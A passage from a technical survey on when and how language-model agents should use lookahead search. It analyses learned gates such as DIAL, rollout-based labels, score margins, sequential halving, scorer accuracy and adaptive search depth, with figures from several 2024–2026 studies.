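| Plancraft | 23.3 | 20.5 | −2.8 | −9.3 |
| TextWorldExpress | 99.0 | 96.2 | −2.8 | +28.7 |
| APPS | 73.0 | 70.5 | −2.5 | +10.0 |

Reversing the weights lowered success by 23 to 37 points on three tasks, so the fitted gates had clearly learned something useful. Li and colleagues conclude that a gate with the wrong direction is worse than no lookahead on these tasks, but their figures show this only for FEVER. On HotpotQA and WebShop, the reversed gate still beat the base policy. Its success rate fell mostly because it skipped helpful rollouts.

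The result for FEVER is hard to explain. The search there scores candidates against the correct verdict, yet the agent did 24 points worse with search at the wrong steps than with no search. Perhaps no candidate late in an episode leads to a correct verdict within three steps, so they all tie and the agent acts without guidance until it runs out of steps.

The experiment also reverses all the features together, so it shows that the direction of at least one feature matters, but not that the direction of entropy does. The step number could account for the result, since it was the strongest single predictor on both HotpotQA and FEVER. Reversal can also change how often the agent looks ahead. Comparing each gate with one that looks ahead equally often at random steps would separate this effect from the effect of direction.

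### A label that cannot record a loss

On Plancraft, where a gate would be most useful, DIAL had a success rate of 23.3%, compared with 22.8% for constant lookahead and 29.8% for the base policy, which never looks ahead. The gate saved about half of the extra tokens that constant lookahead uses, but the success rate fell by nearly as much. If the figures come from 600 independent episodes, the 6.5-point gap between DIAL and the base policy is about 2.6 standard errors.

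The gate could not learn to avoid this because of how its training data was labeled. On the four tasks with truncated rollouts, the label compares the chosen action with the base action using the same three-step scores that the search maximizes. Because the base action is one of the candidates, the chosen action can never score lower than it. A harmful choice therefore gets the label 1 if it scored higher and 0 if it tied, and nothing in the data marks it as harmful.

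In effect, the label records whether the search chose a different action from the base policy. A gate trained on it learns to use lookahead where the search is likely to change the action. This helps if the changes are usually right, but if they are usually wrong, the gate uses lookahead in the states where it does the most damage.

The label can be misleading. In the earlier example with five actions and five rollouts each, when the base policy has already chosen the good action, at least one other action still scores strictly higher 37% of the time. In those cases the label records a benefit, even though switching lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

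DIAL looked ahead less and less on Plancraft, from 49% of first steps to under 20% of later ones. From the label, it could have learned only that the search rarely finds a higher-scoring alternative late in the episode, which would happen if most candidates tie at zero. It could not have learned from the label that late rollouts do harm, which is what Li and colleagues conclude. A gate that had learned this should have stopped looking ahead altogether or kept only the helpful cases, and its success rate would then have been close to 29.8% or above it.

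The label works better on HotpotQA and FEVER because the score there is based on the correct answer, so a higher score is usually a real improvement. For the same reason, the sign reversals are informative where the score is reliable, but on Plancraft a correlation with the apparent benefit is only weak evidence of a correlation with the true benefit.

### What complete episodes would cost and show

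A better label would come from playing both actions to the end. From the same saved state, one copy of the agent takes the action that lookahead picked and another takes the base action. Both then follow the same policy until the episode ends. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the label is the first copy's result minus the second's, so it can be 1, 0 or −1, where −1 records a loss from lookahead. The average over many pairs is the true benefit of lookahead in that state, given the policy that finishes the episodes.

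In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this kind of comparison to train agents that answer questions by searching for evidence. Their agent scores 1 only if both the answer and the full set of supporting passages are correct. They draw the alternative action independently of the one the agent chose, because otherwise the comparison could shift with the choice. For example, if the alternative were always as good as the chosen action, every difference would be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

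The main difficulty is noise. For M independent pairs from the same state, Meng and colleagues give a margin of error of

√(2 ln(2/δ) / M),

where δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. With δ = 0.05, it takes 738 pairs to guarantee a margin of 10 percentage points for a single state. A gate doesn't need this precision everywhere, because it can learn from one pair in each of many states, but the total is still large.

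Suppose the seven-point loss on Plancraft came from ten decisions per episode, each of which lowered the success rate by 0.7 points. If both branches in a pair succeed 30% of the time, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.65. Detecting an average loss of 0.7 points with 80% probability would then take about 67,000 pairs. Most of these pairs are unnecessary, because the difference is zero whenever the search keeps the base action. If the search changes only three of the ten decisions, each change lowers the success rate by about 2.3 points, and about 6,000 pairs from those decisions are enough.

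On Plancraft, where an episode has up to 30 steps, DIAL's 50 exploration episodes contain at most about 750 lookahead decisions. If the search changed the action in 30% of them, running one pair of branches for each change would reliably detect an average loss only if it were 12 points or more. Each pair takes at most 60 steps, fewer than the 75 simulated steps that one lookahead decision can use, so the difficulty is the number of decisions needed. Learning in which states lookahead hurts would take even more decisions than detecting the average loss.

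Meng and colleagues reduce the cost by replaying only some decisions. A learned model predicts the difference d for every decision, and the program replays each one with a known probability q. If a replay gives the difference D, the estimate becomes

d + (D − d)/q,

and without a replay it stays at d. Suppose the prediction is 0.1, the true difference is always −1, and q is 0.5. Half the time the estimate is 0.1 and half the time it is −2.1, so it averages −1 and the prediction's error cancels out. Rarely checked decisions get much larger corrections, which makes the estimates noisy.

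Replaying episodes to the end took about twice as much computation as ordinary training on the final score, for the same number of original training episodes. It raised the share of fully correct results on HotpotQA to 56.7%, 4.2 points more than another method achieved with the same number of replays. When 20% of the labels from the program's answer checker were wrong, the advantage on a second question set almost disappeared. So playing episodes to the end removes truncation error but still requires a reliable measure of success. It also requires an environment that the program can reset exactly, which rules out many live websites.

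A much simpler check would have caught the problem on Plancraft. After fitting the gate, the designer can run a few hundred complete episodes with it and the same number without lookahead, then switch lookahead off if the gated agent does worse. This prevents a loss as large as DIAL's, though it doesn't show in which states lookahead hurts.

Other learned gates are also based on the final result or a later gain. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) samples many continuations to estimate how much each step of a model's reasoning contributes to its final prediction, and drops the steps that contribute little. *RISE* (2026) decides after every simulated step whether a longer rollout is worth the extra computation, much like the classical value-of-computation rule. Such a gate can still be wrong if the gain it learns to predict differs from success.

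### Learning when to plan from the reward

An agent can also learn when to think ahead without labels for individual decisions. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to decide at each step whether to write a new plan or continue with its old one. The plans are text, without rollouts or scores, so the results are only indirect evidence about lookahead search. But the decision is similar, and so is the possible harm, because an agent that keeps changing its plan can end up going back and forth.

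They define the benefit of planning as the expected future reward with the new plan minus that with the old one. Like the true benefit of lookahead, it can be negative. The agent never calculates this benefit. Reinforcement learning adjusts the whole model to earn more reward over its episodes, and harmful plans lower that reward, so they become less frequent during training.

The main test was Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft in which the agent earns rewards for achievements such as making tools. A model with 70 billion parameters and no extra training earned a reward of 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and lost most of the improvement, but it was no worse than never planning. For a model with 8 billion parameters,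 the reward fell sharply as planning became more frequent.

Paglieri and colleagues then trained the smaller model in several ways:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Reward, never plans | Reward, decides when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

When trained only on the reward, without examples, the agent that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't and used about 20 times as many tokens. When it first imitated a larger model that planned at various intervals, the same kind of training produced the best result in the study, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter model's best. Telling models to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because they tended to plan either always or never.

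This training improved the agent's plans and actions as well as its timing, and the comparison doesn't include an equally trained agent that plans on a fixed schedule. The gain from 0.298 to 0.387 therefore shows that learning to plan helped, but not how much of the gain came from choosing when to plan. Most training runs took one to two days on eight graphics processors, or roughly 200 to 400 processor-hours, while DIAL's exploration took about two processor-hours for each task and model, on an older type of processor. DIAL gets a separate label for every lookahead decision, but those labels cannot detect harm. Reinforcement learning can, but it has to infer from one total reward which of many decisions caused the harm.

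## Which changes to the search reduce the losses?

A gate controls only when the agent searches. Designers can also change how the agent searches and how much weight it gives the scores. Which change helps depends on the error.

### Requiring a clear lead

A simple protection against noise is to leave the base action only when another action wins by a margin. Let b be the base action, a* the candidate with the highest score and m the margin. The agent takes

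a* if score(a*) − score(b) ≥ m, and b otherwise.

With a margin of zero, the agent chooses by score alone. Any positive margin makes it keep the base action in a tie, which might prevent some of the loss on Plancraft. If every score lies within e of the true value, each switch made with a margin of m changes the expected return by at least m − 2e, so a margin of 2e restores the guarantee that lookahead does not lower the expected return. But designers rarely know e, and a margin that large may block most useful switches.

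Suppose an agent has one alternative to its base action. In 80% of states the alternative lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points, and in the other 20% it raises it by the same amount. The agent runs five complete rollouts of each action, so the difference between the two average scores has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.32. If this error is normally distributed, the margin has the following effect on each decision:

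| Margin | Switches when the alternative is worse | Switches when it is better | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 74% | −1.3 |
| 0.20 | 10% | 50% | +0.4 |
| 0.35 | 4% | 32% | +0.6 |
| 0.60 | 1% | 10% | +0.3 |

A margin of 0.35 gives up more than half of the good switches but avoids most of the bad ones, which are more common to begin with. It is also close to the best possible margin, which in this case is

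m = (s² / 2d) × ln((1 − q)/q).

Here, s is the standard deviation of the error, d is the size of the true difference (0.2), and q is the share of states in which the alternative is better. At this lead, the evidence for the alternative balances the initial odds against it.

Because s² is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts, an agent that runs 50 rollouts per action needs a margin of only 0.035. With that margin it gains 3.7 of a possible 4 points per decision, but with the old margin of 0.35 it would gain only 0.3. Designers therefore have to reset the margin when they change the number of rollouts.

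*Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin for agents that operate phones, websites and desktop programs. The agent's model proposes its default action and eight random samples. A separate model takes a screenshot with the proposed tap drawn on it and estimates the probability that the action is right. The agent leaves its default only if the default scores below a threshold and another action beats it by the margin. The method uses no rollouts, so its results are evidence about this rule but not about lookahead. For one small model, the method raised the share of correct steps from 60.7% to 65.4%, averaged over six test sets.

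Always taking the highest-scoring action brought a similar gain but changed far more steps, so with this scorer the rule mainly avoided unnecessary changes. The rule also did not fully protect against a weaker scorer. When Fan and colleagues used it with a critic from earlier work, two of three agents became less accurate at locating items on professional software screens, by less than one percentage point. They had chosen the thresholds on a different test set, and a margin that suits one set can be too small for another.

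### More rollouts or fewer candidates

In the two-action case, an agent without a margin needs nine rollouts of each action to break even. If it can't run more rollouts in total, it can compare fewer candidates. With 25 rollouts, for example, cutting the candidates from five to three raises the rollouts for each from five to about eight and reduces the random error by 23%. However, the agent may drop the best action before testing it.

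The best number of candidates differed between studies. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), an agent that predicted the results of eight candidates succeeded more often on its first try than one that considered a single candidate, by 5.3 points on ALFWorld and 3.4 on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school experiments. With 16 candidates, its first-try success on ScienceWorld fell. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), simulated robots that used a trained value estimator to score actions succeeded more often as the number of candidates rose to 32, though the gains beyond eight were small. A limit on candidates therefore makes most sense when the scores are poor, and a designer has to find the right limit by testing.

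### Sequential halving

An agent can also start with many candidates and drop the weak ones as it gathers evidence. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a language model that solves problems line by line. The model samples possible next lines, and a second network, called the value network, estimates how likely each partial solution is to end in a correct answer. The standard search method, modeled on the chess and Go program AlphaZero, spends most simulations on lines that look promising early and tends to choose the line it has visited most.

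With larger budgets, this method became less accurate. When Ugadiarov and colleagues examined search trees that had led to wrong answers, they found that the search had concentrated on a few lines and neglected possibly better ones. Their replacement, ReSCALE, chooses the next line as follows:

1. Each sampled line gets a starting score of g + ln p, where p is its probability according to the language model and g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The program keeps the M lines with the highest scores. The Gumbel distribution has a useful property here: keeping the top M is the same as drawing M different lines at random, with more probable lines more likely to come up.
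2. The program divides its simulations equally among log₂ M rounds, and in each round it divides them equally among the remaining lines.
3. After each round it drops the half with the lowest g + ln p + (50 + n)v. Here v is the line's average value in the simulations, and n is the largest number of simulations that any line has received.
4. It takes the last remaining line.

With eight lines and 24 simulations, the program runs three rounds of eight simulations. Each line gets one simulation in the first round, the four remaining lines get two each in the second, and the last two get four each in the third. The last two lines therefore get seven simulations each in total, compared with three if the program had divided all 24 equally.

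The score in step 3 also contains a kind of margin, because it includes the model's own preference. Without the random noise, if the model gives one line a tenth of the probability of another, the less probable line needs a v that is higher by ln 10/(50 + n) to match the other's score. This lead is 0.040 when n is 7 and 0.009 when n is 200, so it shrinks as the evidence grows, as in the two-action case.

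Ugadiarov and colleagues tested both methods with Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, on school math problems (GSM8K) and on Game24, where the task is to make 24 from four numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero method | 56.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K, ReSCALE | 55.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
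| Game24, AlphaZero method | 74.4 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Game24, ReSCALE | 71.6 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

ReSCALE's accuracy rose with every increase in the token budget, while the AlphaZero method's accuracy fell by 3.1 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on Game24 between the medium and large budgets. The large budget was 16,000 to 18,000 tokens on GSM8K and 4,000 to 6,000 on Game24. The loss on Game24 is small, since accuracy varied by about a point between search settings at the same budget. In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE reached 60.1%. Its accuracy fell by 4.7 points without sequential halving and by 1.7 without the Gumbel noise.

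Both methods used the same language model and value network, so the difference came from how the search used them. But at the small budget, the AlphaZero method was slightly ahead on both tasks. ReSCALE's best average on GSM8K was only 1.7 points above the AlphaZero method's best and took more than twice as many tokens. The results don't include the model's accuracy with a single answer, so they show that a larger search did harm, but not that the lookahead gain was negative. Even with the large budget, the AlphaZero method did no worse than picking the highest-valued of 32 complete answers, which scored 53.4% on GSM8K and 54.1% on Game24.

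### How accurate must the scores be?

Halving can't correct a score that favors the wrong actions. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate a scorer has to be for search to help. They had the language model CodeLlama-13B turn questions into database queries. Their scorer had access to the correct result, and it gave the true score with a chosen probability and the reversed score otherwise. It had to be right about 80% of the time before any form of search beat the query the model wrote by default. Tree search, which completes partial queries in simulation and scores the results, needed about 90% accuracy to beat the simpler method of scoring five finished queries.

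They then used language models as scorers. On 400 questions from the Spider benchmark, the default query was correct 62.3% of the time. The table shows how often, in percent, each scorer ranked a correct query above a wrong one and how often tree search with that scorer found a correct query.

| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly | Tree search correct | Pairs ranked correctly, with execution | Tree search correct, with execution |
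|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 55.5 | 83.6 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 56.2 | 90.0 | 66.0 |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained as a scorer | 69.7 | 56.0 | 88.5 | 67.5 |

When the queries were not run, tree search lowered accuracy by six to seven points with all three scorers. Each loss is a little under two standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Chen and colleagues examined 50 wrongly ranked pairs from another benchmark and found that in half of them CodeLlama had preferred a query that could not run. They therefore ran every query, gave a score of zero to those that failed, and showed the scorer the first rows of the result. With these changes, tree search matched or beat the default query.

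The 80% threshold doesn't apply to every task. Tree search with GPT-3.5 solved 50% of 100 school mathematics problems, although the scorer ranked only 72% of pairs correctly. The model's default answers were right on 39.4% of the full set of 500 problems.

A formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) helps to explain why removing bad queries works so well. Suppose a scorer labels every candidate as right or wrong. A share p of the candidates is right, the scorer accepts a wrong candidate with probability α, and it rejects a right one with probability β. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the chosen one is right approaches

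p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

If 30% of candidates are right and both error rates are 20%, this limit is 63%. An agent whose base policy is right 65% of the time would lose accuracy with this scorer however many candidates it considered. Halving the rate of wrongly accepted candidates raises the limit to 77%, while halving the rate of wrongly rejected ones raises it only to 66%. The formula assumes that the scorer's errors are independent, but a model may make the same mistake about many similar candidates.

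### Learning scores from complete attempts

Some tasks have no check as easy as running a query. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) studied agents that fix bugs in existing software. The agent works in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system, whose state can't be reliably saved and restored mid-task, which rules out ordinary rollouts. The researchers instead collected 80,000 complete attempts, tested whether each had fixed the bug, and trained a language model, called a critic, to estimate the chance of success from any action. The critic's estimates cover the whole remaining task, so no simulated future gets cut off.

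The agent used the critic in two ways. With one-step lookahead, it sampled four possible actions and took the one with the highest estimate. With trajectory selection, it made several attempts from start to finish and submitted the one whose last action had the highest estimate. The table gives success rates, in percent, on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

| Method | Agent based on Qwen | Agent based on GPT-4o |
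|---|---|---|
| No search | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| One-step lookahead | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| Best of five attempts | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| One-step lookahead and best of five attempts | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| One-step lookahead and best of ten attempts | 44.1 | – |

Lookahead helped both agents, although the critic's training data included no attempts by GPT-4o. On the full benchmark, the Qwen agent reached 40.8% with eight actions per step and 15 attempts.

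The critic was still subject to the optimizer's curse. When the agent used the critic's estimates to choose actions, failed attempts received higher estimates than they had without lookahead. The gain also leveled off at about eight candidate actions. Zainullina and colleagues suggest retraining the critic on the failures the search finds, but they did not test this.

Tree search can also provide training data for a value model. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a navigation agent that succeeded 39.2% of the time with a single proposed action and 43.3% when it took a majority vote among several. Its success rate was 50.8% with a value model trained on ordinary episodes and 56.1% with one trained on tree-search results. Training on these results gives the agent much of the benefit of a search without running one at every step.

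Judging candidate actions side by side can also raise the success rate. In *Agent Alpha* (2026), a computer-use agent with tree search succeeded 64.3% of the time when a language model compared the candidates with each other and 58.0% when the model rated each one alone. Success fell to 45.4% when the search passed the average value of later steps up the tree instead of the highest, even though taking the highest value is prone to the optimizer's curse.

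Designers can also lower the scores of candidates whose estimates are least reliable, as Hallak and colleagues did for unusual actions in Atari games. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that, in a simplified model, lowering scores by the right amount works better than choosing the candidate with the highest unadjusted score. The experimental results in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) mostly agree, but many of the differences are not statistically significant.

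### Adjusting the depth during the task

At each step, the agent in *Imagine-then-Plan* chooses how far to look ahead. It simulates future steps with a language model trained to predict the next observation. When the depth was fixed instead, the success rate in ALFWorld was highest at three steps and fell at greater depths. The simulator's predictions became less accurate with each further step, which probably explains the decline.

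In the version where the agent needs no extra training, it reads the task and the current state and chooses how many steps to simulate, which can be zero. It then reads the simulated future and decides what to do, without using numerical scores. With Qwen3-8B, this agent completed 41.4% of 140 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 19.3% for a standard agent that doesn't simulate. But another agent that doesn't simulate, and instead spent similar computation on proposing several actions and choosing among them, completed 36.4%. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra computation. The remaining five points represent seven tasks and could be due to chance.

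A second version learns the depth from expert demonstrations. For each expert action, the program simulates k steps ahead and measures how probable the agent considers that action after reading the simulation. It labels the step with the k that maximizes

ln P(expert action, given k simulated steps) − λk.

With the penalty λ set to 0.2, a further simulated step is worthwhile only if it makes the expert's action at least 1.22 times as probable. The resulting depth labels are rough because the simulation starts with the expert's action and may reveal it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the depth and the actions, with a penalty for each simulated step.

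This version completed 88.6% of the tasks. Without the reinforcement learning it completed 71.4%, barely more than the 70.7% completed by an agent that had only imitated the demonstrations. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on reinforcement learning, which also trained the agent's actions, so these figures don't show how much the choice of depth contributed. In direct comparisons, agents with adaptive depth succeeded more often and used less computation than agents with fixed or random depth. But for the trained version, the random-depth agent did not get the same reinforcement learning, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth either.

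### Looking further only at hard steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) measured the effect of lookahead separately for easy and hard steps. The models solved Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces have to swap sides on a row of 2n + 1 squares. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13, and a single mistake ruins it. The prompt explained the strategy, so the models only had to choose the next move and write down the resulting board.

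Most steps were easy, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. They often dropped or added a piece in a long row of identical ones. Because a model repeated the same mistake, a majority vote among its answers selected the wrong one.

When o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, looked ahead by writing out the next eight moves instead of one, its accuracy fell slightly on easy steps but rose on the hardest. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that a wrong board leads to contradictions a few moves later, which the model can notice and correct.

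Their method uses lookahead only where it is likely to help. The model first answers each step several times independently. If the answers all agree, the program accepts that answer. If not, the model writes eight-move continuations from both the current and the previous board, and the program discards any that contradict the moves already made. Each remaining continuation counts as one vote for the next move and board, and voting continues until one option leads by three votes. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that o4-mini solved completely.

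| Method | n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| One step at a time, with voting | 76 | 16 | 0 |
| LEAD with shortened continuations | 100 | 32 | 28 |
| LEAD | 100 | 56 | 76 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of lookahead. The shortened continuations stop at the move in question, and continuing past that move raised success at n = 13 from 28% to 76%. With 50 runs for each method, this difference is more than five standard errors. But LEAD used about seven million tokens per puzzle at n = 13, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

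The test for disagreement fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the program then never looks ahead. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 that Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the first round to 70 answers per step. LEAD then solved 80% of the puzzles but used 44 million tokens on each. The method also suits this puzzle unusually well, because the rules are known and every board can be checked against the ones before it.

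### Using the scores as advice

When a score doesn't directly measure success, the agent can consider it when choosing an action without always taking the highest-scoring one. *Using Action-Conditioned Lookahead in a Learned Game Policy* (Jiang, 2026) tested this in Tank Trouble, a game in which two tanks fire ricocheting shells in a maze. For each of nine movements, a simulator predicted the next 0.96 seconds and scored how safe the tank would be, from −1 to 1, though the safest movement doesn't necessarily win the duel.

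Jiang added these scores to an already trained neural network in several ways. In one version, the network received them as inputs alongside its other observations, so it could learn when safety mattered. In another, the program multiplied each score by a learned weight w and added the result to the network's preference for the corresponding movement. A third version used the scores only as training targets. The table shows each version's change in win rate, in percentage points, against two fixed opponents.

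| Use of the scores | Rule-based opponent | Planning opponent |
|---|---|---|
| As inputs | +9.5 | +7.3 |
| Added to the preferences | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Both | +10.8 | +9.6 |
| Only as training targets | −5.0 | −1.3 |

Each figure is an average of three training runs, all continued from the same trained network. When the scores are used as inputs, the 95% intervals run from about 3 to 16 points against the first opponent and from 6.5 to 8 against the second. When the scores are added to the preferences, both intervals include zero. These runs can't show whether another network or game would give the same result.

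Adding the scores had little effect partly because of simple arithmetic. If the network prefers action k to action a by z, the added scores change the choice only when

w × (score(a) − score(k)) > z.

With w = 0.5, for example, the scores can shift the comparison by at most 1, so k always wins if z is greater than 1. The network's own preference therefore works like a margin. In the version that used the scores both ways, removing the added term changed at most six of 9,216 recorded choices. Jiang did not test letting the scores alone choose the movement, so the study doesn't measure how much harm that would do.

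Among language-model agents that read simulated results without further training, the one in *Imagine-then-Plan* improved, but six of Qian and colleagues' nine models did worse when they could use a simulator. The network in Tank Trouble trained with the scores for more than four million further steps, so it had a chance to learn when to ignore them.
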